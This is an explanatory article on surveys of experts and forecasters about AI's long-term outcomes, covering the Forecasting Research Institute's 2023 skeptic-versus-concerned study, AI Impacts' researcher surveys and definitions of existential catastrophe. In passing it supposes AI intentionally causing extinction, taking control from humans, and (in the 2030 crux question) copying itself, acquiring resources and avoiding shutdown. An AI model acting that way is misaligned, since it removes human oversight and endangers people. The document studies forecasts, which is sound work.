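# Expert and forecaster judgements about AI outcomes other than existential catastrophe

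## What experts and forecasters are asked about AI's long-term outcomes

Researchers often ask people for probabilities about the long-term outcomes of artificial intelligence. The best known is P(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly final outcome. Researchers also ask about other outcomes, and a person's P(doom) is a poor guide to those answers. They ask how likely AI is to leave people far better off, change little, do great damage that humanity survives, prop up a dictatorship or end human control of the world. Some also ask whether powerful AI will arrive at all.

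People who think AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe this century may still worry about its long-term effects. In a small 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies how people make predictions, brought together eleven "skeptics" who thought AI very unlikely to end humanity and eleven "concerned" participants who thought it a serious possibility. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the skeptics finished with a median probability of 0.12% that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. They gave about 30% to severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, counting extinction, a collapse in population and very low well-being. The two answers are compatible because the second question covers a longer period and a wider set of harms. One skeptic also wrote that the group would regard even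 a 1% risk as high.

### What kind of number this is

A forecaster who writes "20%" is stating a degree of belief, which philosophers call a subjective probability or credence. None of these figures is an observed frequency, because there is no record of other civilisations that built powerful AI from which to calculate one. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) takes the relevant probability to be roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on today's evidence. Bostrom's example is a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion. Even if the cave is empty, someone who can't tell should treat it as unsafe when deciding whether to walk in. Surveys collect the credences of actual people, who may be much less reasonable than Bostrom's ideal observer.

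Bostrom adds a warning about very small probabilities. Suppose an argument puts the risk of some disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument has a fatal flaw, in which case the risk is 1%. The possible flaw alone contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times the original estimate, so almost all of the risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

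Forecasters also find such numbers hard to pin down. One skeptic in the 2023 study raised a forecast a hundredfold during the project and admitted to "very little in the way of logic" for the last step. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, said in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024) that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events, and that the published figures may be too high or too low. It seems safer to read 0.12% as "well under 1%" than as a figure accurate to two digits.

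Most studies report a median forecast, the middle answer in a group, which keeps one extreme answer from shifting the result much but hides the spread. The skeptics' median was 0.12%, but their final answers ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, with a mean of 0.46%, nearly four times the median. The concerned group's answers ranged from 2.4% to 55%, with a median of 20%. The most worried skeptic and the least worried member of the concerned group were therefore only 0.4 percentage points apart, although the two medians differed by about 20 points.

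### How anyone would know who was right

A forecast needs resolution criteria, which are rules for deciding whether the event has happened. In the 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant that, for at least a million years beginning before 2100, either world output stayed below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the human population stayed below one million.

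Details like these change forecasters' answers. One skeptic raised a forecast partly because they noticed that a collapse this century that led to extinction in, say, 2120 or 2220 would still count. They later lowered it, partly because they worked out that output below $1 trillion would imply the deaths of at least about 85% of the population.

Questions about vaguer outcomes have to be resolved by people's judgement. The study defines "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. No instrument measures that, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) counts the threshold as met when more than 60% of a standing panel of US economists agree that AI has passed it. FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, includes a question that relies on judgement even more. Experts predict what share of their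 own panel will say in 2030 that a given scenario best matches the state of AI. These predictions about colleagues' opinions are easy to confuse with probabilities that the scenario will come true.

Researchers can score a forecast once the event has resolved. Over many questions they can check, for instance, whether the events to which someone gave 70% happened about 70% of the time. Nobody can do this yet for forecasts about 2100, and for some outcomes it would not be possible even then. If humanity were extinct, no one would be left to score the forecasts, and on a literal reading of the 2023 criteria, a collapse that began in 2099 would take another million years to confirm.

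The available evidence on forecasting accuracy covers much shorter periods. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most research on this kind of forecasting covers geopolitical questions up to two years ahead. In one large comparison, the average question stayed open for 214 days. They also cite work by Philip Tetlock and others in which experts beat simple extrapolation on some questions over 25 years, though they were far less accurate than over two. On AI specifically, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checked forecasts from a 2025 survey after one year. Most of the short-range questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) 2023 study resolve in 2030. FRI leaves open how much a good record on those questions should increase trust in the same person's forecasts for 2100.

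### The range of outcomes

The 2023 study set boundaries for the outcomes using life evaluation, a person's rating of their own life from 0 to 10. The measure was the median country's score, which for 2020–2022 was Bolivia's, at 5.684.

**Flourishing** means that people have built and used powerful AI, the median country scores above 8, and the population has not fallen below half its 2023 level. **A world much like today's** has the same population floor, but the median country scores between 4 and 8, a range wide enough to include a good deal of progress or decline.

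**Survivable disaster** covers events that kill a vast number of people without causing human extinction. The study set the threshold at a population below half the 2023 level. Some skeptics were also thinking of a collapse of civilisation through war or economic ruin, after which humanity recovers and either controls AI or does without it.

**Lasting misery or oppression** can occur without mass death. The study asked about a median score below 4 and divided the cases by cause. In one group, people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example by building a global surveillance state. In the other, AI lowers well-being without human intent, through accidents or because its goals conflict with human ones. The wording does not require the misery to be permanent, so a terrible few decades around 2100 might qualify.

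**Loss of human control** can overlap with the other outcomes, since people might live well or badly in a world run by AI. FRI asked separately when, if ever, participants would agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. Some participants did not regard this as necessarily bad.

Lastly, **powerful AI may never be developed, or may go largely unused** because it costs too much or because people collectively decide not to deploy it. Discussions of P(doom) tend to overlook this possibility, and a forecaster who gives it substantial probability has less left to assign to other outcomes.

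A few skeptics expected humans and AI to merge gradually, which would not fit any of the study's criteria cleanly.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The usual term for the worst outcomes comes from philosophy, where it has a wider meaning than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in 2002. The definition that the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page reproduces already had two branches, the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and a permanent, drastic curtailment of its potential. In 2013 Bostrom kept both and described the second as the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He then distinguished four classes:

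- **Human extinction** before technological maturity, by which he means something close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that is feasible.
- **Permanent stagnation**, in which humanity survives but never reaches that maturity.
- **Flawed realization**, in which humanity reaches it in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. One example is a rich civilisation of machines that have no conscious experience.
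- **Subsequent ruination**, in which a good start at maturity later goes permanently wrong.

People can survive in the last three classes. The first two are descriptive, while the other two depend on a judgement of what makes a future good, as Bostrom points out. Two forecasters might therefore agree on everything that will happen and still report different probabilities of existential catastrophe, because they disagree about whether the result is dismal.

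The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*). *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) lists three forms: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but locked into a terrible form. The loss must be permanent, so a worldwide collapse from which people recover is a global catastrophe but not an existential one, according to the entry on the concept at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

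Permanence is also very hard to observe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a totalitarian regime that takes over the world with the help of AI and looks set to last for ever. People living shortly after the takeover could not be certain that the regime would last. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the value of humanity's future, they could not yet say whether one had occurred. Greaves leans towards a definition based on expected value, under which the takeover could count at once because it worsens humanity's prospects. That definition is tidier in theory but would give survey writers nothing simple to measure. Greaves also discusses Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt's "existential eucatastrophe", an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad.

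Survey designers often ask about outcomes they can count, usually deaths. Forecasters in FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the probability of a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and separately the probability of extinction. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster (a generalist with a track record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts) gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Neither question covered outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship that kept its subjects alive.

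The 2023 definition added collapse but still left out Ord's dystopia. Because of this omission, one concerned participant cut a forecast of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people do not immediately die out. The participant put about 10% on such a takeover, so the lower published forecast does not imply a ten-point rise in the chance of a good outcome.

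The table compares each outcome with the two standards. The entries are judgements about how the definitions apply to each case, so they are open to argument, particularly in the middle column.

| Outcome | Existential catastrophe for Bostrom? | Under the 2023 criteria of Rosenberg and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | No, if it lasts | No |
| A world much like today's | Yes, if progress stops for good | No |
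| Survivable disaster | Only if humanity never recovers | Only below the output or population floor for a million years |
| Lasting misery or oppression | Yes, if permanent | No, if population and output hold up |
| Loss of human control | Depends on the future that AI brings about | Only if extinction or collapse follows |
| Powerful AI never built or deployed | Possibly, if it bars technological maturity for ever | No |

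### Who answers

Most of the forecasts come from five groups of people. AI researchers are the most numerous of the experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)* describes the AI Impacts survey, which goes to thousands of authors at a leading machine-learning conference, as the largest of its kind. Specialists in AI safety and policy know the arguments about risk better than most researchers do, but many of them chose the field because they were already worried. Economists know how technologies spread through an economy, and superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts. Members of the general public have neither expertise nor a track record, but the outcome will affect them. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed several of these groups about AI's economic effects. Its respondents were 69 economists,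 52 specialists in AI industry or policy, 38 forecasters chosen for their accuracy and 401 members of the public.

How researchers pick respondents matters as much as how they label them. For the 2023 study, FRI chose eleven skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had already put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%. It chose concerned participants whom it expected to put the probability above 10%, starting from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. This selection suits a study of why people disagree, but it means that neither group's median is an estimate of what superforecasters or AI experts in general believe.

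### Four ways to put the question

The broadest method is a **good-to-bad scale**, where respondents divide 100% among a few bands from extremely good to extremely bad. It is quick and gives good outcomes as much space as bad ones, but each respondent decides what "bad" means, so a dictatorship and a long recession may end up in the same band.

A **list of exclusive outcomes** replaces the bands with descriptions of futures, at most one of which can come true. FRI's 2023 list had eleven, the last being "Other". The format makes people face trade-offs, since giving more probability to flourishing means giving less to other outcomes. It is also laborious, and it depends on the designers having thought of the right futures.

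In **severity ratings of separate harms**, respondents consider harms such as fraud, mass unemployment or loss of control, and judge how bad each could be and perhaps how likely it is. Several harms can happen together, so the ratings need not add up to a fixed total. They show which dangers respondents rank highest, but they cannot be used to work out the probability of a future as a whole.

The fourth kind is the **conditional forecast of a measurable quantity**. Researchers describe a scenario, such as very rapid AI progress by 2030, and ask what economic growth or life expectancy would be if it happened. This isolates what respondents think would follow from the scenario, whereas an ordinary forecast also depends on how likely they think the scenario is.

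The same logic runs in the other direction, from a quantity to a catastrophe, and the 2023 study has a good example. FRI asked about "transformative growth", a year by 2070 in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. A concerned participant with the alias Vincent thought this 35% likely, and put existential catastrophe by 2100 at 60% if it happened and 13.9% if it did not. Weighting the two cases gives Vincent's overall probability:

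0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 13.9% ≈ 30%

Another, with the alias Stella, gave the growth 52%, and put catastrophe at 1% with it and 19.8% without it:

0.52 × 1% + 0.48 × 19.8% ≈ 10%

A set of forecasts is inconsistent if the first product exceeds the overall probability. Rosenberg and colleagues checked 647 sets for this and discarded six inconsistent sets that participants had not corrected.

Vincent and Stella both pass, but they interpret explosive growth in opposite ways. Vincent would take it as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella had read the resolution criteria, which exclude anything produced by AI outside human control, and concluded that growth on that scale would mean people had learned to control AI.

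## Surveys that ask how good or bad superhuman AI will be

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run four surveys since 2016 asking AI researchers how likely they think a range of outcomes is, from good to bad. News reports usually focus on the answers about the worst outcomes, but the researchers also estimated how likely the better ones were. In 2023, about two thirds thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one.

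### How the question works

The question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, do not count. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and judge its overall long-run effect on humanity by dividing 100% among five categories: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. Only the two extreme categories come with examples, which are rapid growth in human flourishing for "extremely good" and human extinction for "extremely bad".

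A researcher might answer 20%, 35%, 20%, 15% and 10%, from the best outcome to the worst. The two good categories add up to 55% and the two bad ones to 25%, so this person is an optimist on balance. But they also give a 10% chance to an outcome in the same category as extinction. A newspaper could accurately report either that the researcher expects AI to be good for humanity or that the researcher sees a one in ten chance of disaster.

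That 10% is conditional on someone building HLMI. If the researcher thinks there is a 70% chance that anyone ever does, the answer contributes 0.70 × 10%, or 7%, to their overall probability of an extremely bad outcome. The question does not cover damage from weaker AI, which would add to that probability. The scale also has no option for a future in which powerful AI never arrives. It does cover a future in which people build HLMI but hardly use it, presumably under "more or less neutral".

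Each person's five answers add up to 100%, so the five group means do too, but the medians may not. For example, the median for the worst category can be 5% without the other four medians adding up to 95%.

### From Müller and Bostrom to AI Impacts

The scale is older than AI Impacts' surveys. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a survey of AI experts that the philosophers Müller and Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013. Respondents put the chance that HLMI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three.

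Their HLMI was a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a 2016 survey in which AI Impacts and its collaborators used a stricter definition, requiring machines to do all tasks better than people and cost less. The answers in the two surveys are therefore conditional on different events, and it would be a mistake to read the difference between them as a trend.

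The samples also differ. Müller and Bostrom had 170 respondents, and the largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that people in this specialised area may be predisposed to expect HLMI early. Their judgements of how good or bad it would be are probably skewed too, since people who choose to work on general intelligence are likely to have unusual views about its effects, but it is hard to say in which direction.

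AI Impacts invited everyone it could reach who had recently published at leading machine-learning venues, at first the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 20% probability to a neutral outcome, 10% to an on-balance bad one and 5% to an extremely bad one.

A separate survey in 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), produced medians of 16%, 10% and 2% for the same three categories. The means were 18%, 16% and 7%, which leaves about 59% for the two good categories together. Eleven percent of respondents put 100% on good outcomes. *Forecasting AI Progress* suggests that this could be overconfidence, which seems fair, because it amounts to certainty about the long-run effects of a technology that did not exist.

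### The 2022 and 2023 results

AI Impacts repeated its survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents, and again in October 2023, with 2,778. For the 2023 survey, it invited authors from six venues instead of two. It kept almost all of the questions the same.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that 68.3% of respondents to their 2023 survey considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of this group, 48.4% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who considered bad outcomes more likely, 58.6% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Of all respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremes.

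Multiplying two of these figures shows how far hope and worry overlap:

0.683 × 48.4% ≈ 33%

About a third of all respondents expected AI to do more good than harm but also gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In total, 57.8% of respondents gave it at least that chance. Optimists therefore made up more than half of this larger group, which a headline might describe as worried about catastrophe.

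The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. A fairly small group pulled the mean up, with 38% of respondents giving at least 10% and one in ten giving at least 25%.

The year before, the mean had been 14%, and 48% of respondents had given at least 10%. The average probability of extreme outcomes, good and bad together, also fell a little, while the medians hardly moved. The wider pool of invitations probably did not cause these declines. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, peer-reviewed version, October 2025) compared authors from the four new venues with authors from the original two and found similar opinions.

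In a second question, AI Impacts asked respondents for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents did not have to divide 100% among a list of outcomes. Some saw one of two variants instead, which either named loss of control as the cause or set a 100-year time limit.

The mean answer to the direct question was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and the median was 5% in both years. Only 149 people answered this version in 2022, so the comparison is rough. Still, the two questions give conflicting evidence on whether researchers became less worried after the release of ChatGPT.

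### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the fourth and latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

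Portfolio's report covers the direct question about extinction and disempowerment but does not give the five-part distribution, so the 2023 figures are the most recent available on the balance between good and bad outcomes.

On the direct question, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubling exaggerates the change, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few more people give answers of 10% or higher. With all three variants of the 2024 question pooled, only 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

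| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | "Extremely bad" in the five-part question | Extinction or severe disempowerment, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | Median 5%, mean 14% | Median 5%, mean 15.7% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Median 5%, mean 9% | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | Not in Portfolio's report | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

Researchers were divided over whether AI progress should slow down. AI Impacts asked them which global pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

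These answers were about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and AI changed a great deal in that time. Portfolio also reports that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts invites participants.

A small online poll from October 2026 is more recent but much weaker evidence. The news outlet Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AI's long-term effect on humanity. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected a very good or fairly good effect, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one.

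Cybernews's 9.7% and the 9% from 2023 measure different things. The Cybernews figure is the share of people who expect an extremely negative effect, whereas the 2023 figure is the average probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome. Most of those respondents expected something better.

### What "extremely bad" covers

AI Impacts gives human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome but does not say where the category begins, so each respondent has to decide what else counts. Respondents may also interpret "in the long run" differently. If AI contributed to a war that killed a third of humanity, but the survivors built a splendid civilisation that lasted for a million years, a respondent who thought mainly about the million years could call the overall effect good.

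Grace and colleagues used the direct question to find out what respondents meant by "extremely bad". The answers to the two questions were close, with medians of 5% or 10%, so in the 2024 preprint they suggested that most of the probability on "extremely bad" might refer to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. AI Impacts has since been more cautious, and its October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists the unclear meaning of "extremely bad" among the survey's main weaknesses. Some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction, and in the experience of Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, AI researchers often express more concern about other problems. The direct question does not resolve the ambiguity, because it combines literal extinction with disempowerment that people survive.

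The means are also hard to reconcile. In 2023 respondents gave 9% on average to all extremely bad outcomes, assuming HLMI exists, but 16.2% to extinction or severe disempowerment without that assumption. The second figure should normally be lower, because extinction is only one extremely bad outcome and assuming that HLMI exists ought to make it more likely. A few respondents may think that humanity could lose its power to AI without the result being extremely bad, and others may fear AI that falls short of HLMI. A simpler explanation is that people give less probability to the last of five categories that must add up to 100% than to a frightening outcome they are asked about alone. The blogger thezvi also saw inconsistencies in the 2023 results, and headed a commentary on them in *AI Impacts Survey* "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

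If the question format explains the difference, it is unclear which figure better reflects what people believe. The five-part question makes respondents think about the alternatives, but it also encourages them to spread their probability across the categories. Someone with no firm opinion may put a few points on each just to be safe, which could also explain some of the probability on extremely good outcomes.

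Leaving out the time horizon seems to have made little difference to answers about the worst outcomes. When AI Impacts added "within the next 100 years" to the direct question in 2023, the median stayed at 5% and the mean was 14.4% rather than 16.2%. Different people answered the two versions, and a gap of that size could be chance. Respondents seem either to have had roughly the next century in mind anyway or to have paid little attention to the date. The effect on the middle of the scale was not tested. Someone could expect thirty years of unemployment and unrest followed by centuries of great prosperity, and it is unclear how such a person filled in that part.

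Grace and colleagues also report no follow-up question for the "extremely good" end of the scale, which could mean the end of most disease or a future so good that nobody today can picture it. Some respondents might already count the end of most disease as "on balance good". The survey is therefore fairly solid evidence that most researchers lean towards good outcomes, but it reveals little about how good a future they expect.

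### Who answered, and who did not

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part in its survey. If concerned researchers were more likely to respond, the survey would overstate how worried the field is. The commenter lilly raised this objection under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), arguing that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks and so may not have opened the survey.

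Nonresponse is a serious worry because the 57.8% of respondents who gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome make up roughly 9% of the people AI Impacts contacted. Whether the 57.8% figure holds for everyone contacted depends on how similar the people who didn't reply are to those who did.

AI Impacts first replies that the response rate is normal. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but predicted a rate nearer 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, which is about the size of this one. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. These comparisons show that AI Impacts recruited competently, but not that the people who replied were typical, because a sample can be skewed even when the response rate is normal.

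The survey's design gives better grounds for trusting its results. AI Impacts wrote to each author individually, offered payment (typically $50) and described the topic as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. AI Impacts also calculated a worst case, assuming that the people who dropped out or skipped the extinction question were the least worried, and the median was still 5%.

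The most persuasive check comes from AI Impacts, which asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave the same median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment as everyone else, 5%. Only 10.3% described the topic as a particular interest, so AI safety specialists probably made up no more than about 10% of the sample. lilly's objection therefore fails if it is that the median was 5% because people already very worried about AI responded in large numbers.

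Another version of the objection still stands. Some researchers may not have responded because they consider the subject silly or harmful, and analysing the respondents cannot show what these researchers think. AI Impacts accepts that such researchers exist, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they could be about 10% of non-respondents. In 2024, two of the twelve people who explained why they had declined mentioned effects they feared from such research, such as support for slowing AI down, but twelve explanations are too few to draw conclusions from. AI Impacts suggests paying some non-respondents much more than $50 and comparing their answers with the rest, which would be a far better test.

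AI Impacts also looked up demographic details of people who had not replied. Women took part at about two thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, so the survey probably slightly overstates how extreme the field's expectations are. The effect can't be large, because women were only about a tenth of the researchers invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied at 84% of the overall rate, and those who did reply gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate makes the field look less worried than it is.

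*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns instead that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. This is compatible with lilly's objection, since someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful may see both great promise and great danger in it. If such people reply more often than colleagues who expect AI to matter less, the survey would put too much probability on both extremes and too little on neutral outcomes. The check on people who had thought little about the subject concerned extinction and disempowerment, so it cannot rule out such a bias in the other four categories.

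## Probabilities for a full list of outcomes

AI Impacts lets each respondent decide what counts as "extremely bad". In their 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues instead set numerical boundaries between possible futures and asked 22 people how likely each one was by 2100. The group that was far more worried about extinction also thought flourishing was more likely, while the skeptics gave most of their probability to less dramatic futures.

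### How the project worked

The survey was part of an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Each side has to describe the other's position fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. FRI ran this one in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to its 2022 tournament, where AI experts and superforecasters had disagreed widely about the risk of extinction. Some readers suspected this was because many participants had barely engaged with the arguments for AI risk. FRI therefore limited this project to two groups of eleven people and paid them by the hour for eight weeks.

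The skeptics were asked to begin with Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on how much advanced AI could change the world. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Between calls they argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when an exchange became combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

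This work changed few participants' minds. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the response of policymakers and the public to AI risk, rather than the skeptics' arguments, as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were beginning to react.

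Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the stalemate. In a final survey, each group listed the other side's best arguments in much the same terms as that side did. However, a few participants complained that their opponents had missed the point, and someone can summarise an argument without understanding it well.

FRI also looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. Staff and participants came up with about 250 ideas, and FRI turned a few dozen of them into forecasting questions. The question that seemed likely to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned group's median forecast was 25% and the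 skeptics' was 1%.

Such a finding would make most participants more worried, so it would not bring the groups together at a middle figure. The expected narrowing comes mainly from the case where nobody has found these abilities by 2030, which would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to about 22.8%. Across all possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, FRI calculated that learning the answer would close the median pair's 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 points. None of the other 2030 questions would narrow the gap much more, which suggests that the groups disagree mostly about what happens after 2030.

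### The eleven outcomes

A participant suggested asking about the long term more broadly, and FRI added a survey of outcomes other than existential catastrophe. Participants had to assume that nothing other than AI would wipe out humanity first.

The three "extinction" outcomes in the table also cover a collapse from which humanity never recovers, as in FRI's main question. The other boundaries between outcomes are half the 2023 population and life evaluation scores of 4 and 8. The median country scored about 5.7 in 2023, so its score would have to rise by about 2.3 points for a future to count as flourishing, but fall by only about 1.7 points to reach the lowest band.

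That median gives every country equal weight, whatever its population, so a disaster confined to a few very populous countries might not change it.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned group's median | Skeptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People intentionally use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 2. Powerful AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| 3. Powerful AI causes extinction without human or AI intent | 3% | 0.01% |
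| 4. AI, or people using it, cuts the population below half its 2023 level without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| 5. People deploy powerful AI, and life evaluation is above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| 6. People deploy powerful AI, and life evaluation is between 4 and 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| 7. Life evaluation is below 4, mainly because people use AI to do great harm | 2% | 4% |
| 8. Life evaluation is below 4, mainly because AI lowers well-being without human direction | 1% | 2.5% |
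| 9. People develop powerful AI but do not deploy it widely | 4% | 20.4% |
| 10. Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |
| 11. Other | 4% | 1% |
| Sum of the medians | 91.5% | 78.0% |

Outcomes 5 to 8 also require the population to stay above half its 2023 level. The medians do not add up to 100%, and the shortfall is large for the skeptics.

The concerned group's highest figure is 38% for flourishing, nearly three times the skeptics' 13.5%, even though the concerned group also gave catastrophe a higher probability. The concerned participants expected powerful AI to change the world enormously, and they put 58% of their total probability (53.5 of 91.5 points) on flourishing and the three kinds of extinction, while the skeptics put 17% of theirs on the same four outcomes.

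The skeptics put 72% of their total probability on outcomes 6, 9 and 10, in which life evaluation stays in the middle band or the world has no widely used powerful AI. The concerned group put 28% on them. These outcomes don't necessarily mean that little changes, because outcomes 9 and 10 are defined without regard to how well people live. Outcome 10, for example, would include both a miserable world without powerful AI and a delightful one.

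The medians also don't show how much members of each group disagreed. The concerned group's median probability of flourishing, 38%, is within the middle half of the skeptics' answers, so roughly a quarter or more of the skeptics gave flourishing at least that probability.

### Adding up the bad outcomes

FRI treated six of the outcomes as bad: the three kinds of extinction, the loss of half the population, and the two kinds of very low well-being. Adding the medians gives:

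Concerned group: 0.5 + 12 + 3 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 23.5%

Skeptics: 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 1 + 4 + 2.5 ≈ 7.6%

The two totals are made up of very different outcomes. Extinction accounts for 15.5 of the concerned group's 23.5 points, or about two thirds, but only 0.06 points of the skeptics' total, or under 1%. About 86% of the skeptics' total is for futures in which people survive in large numbers but live badly. The skeptics gave these futures a probability of 6.5%, about twice the concerned group's 3%. The largest single item is people deliberately using AI to do harm.

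FRI also asked directly how likely it was that any of the six outcomes would happen before 2100. The skeptics' median was 7.6%, which matches the sum of their figures for the separate outcomes. The concerned group's median was 35%, well above its sum of 23.5%.

The likely reason is that the concerned participants feared different things. If three people each gave 30% to a different disaster and nothing to the other two, every disaster would have a median of zero, even though all three people saw a 30% chance of something terrible happening. The direct answer is therefore the better guide to how worried the concerned group was overall. The two-thirds share for extinction is also only approximate, because it depends on a sum that is too low.

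### The next thousand years

Participants then estimated the chance of one of the six bad outcomes in two later periods, and the chance that none of them would happen in the next thousand years.

| One of the six bad outcomes occurs | Concerned group's median | Skeptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Sum of the three periods | 39% | 39.6% |
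| Never in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |
| At some point, calculated as 100% minus "never" | 40% | 30% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project gives the totals in the bottom row, 40% and 30%. Subtracting "never" from 100% gives almost the same result as adding up the periods for the concerned group, but the results differ by nearly ten points for the skeptics.

Medians can produce this error in either direction. Suppose one person gives the three periods 8%, 12% and 0%, a second gives 8%, 0% and 22%, and a third gives 0%, 12% and 20%. The medians for the periods are 8%, 12% and 20%, which add up to 40%. But the three people's totals are 20%, 30% and 32%, with a median of 30%. Some participants may also have counted the same event twice, because a dictatorship that lasted from 2090 to 2150 could arguably belong in both of the first two periods. The 30% from the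 single question is safer than the 39.6% because it avoids both problems.

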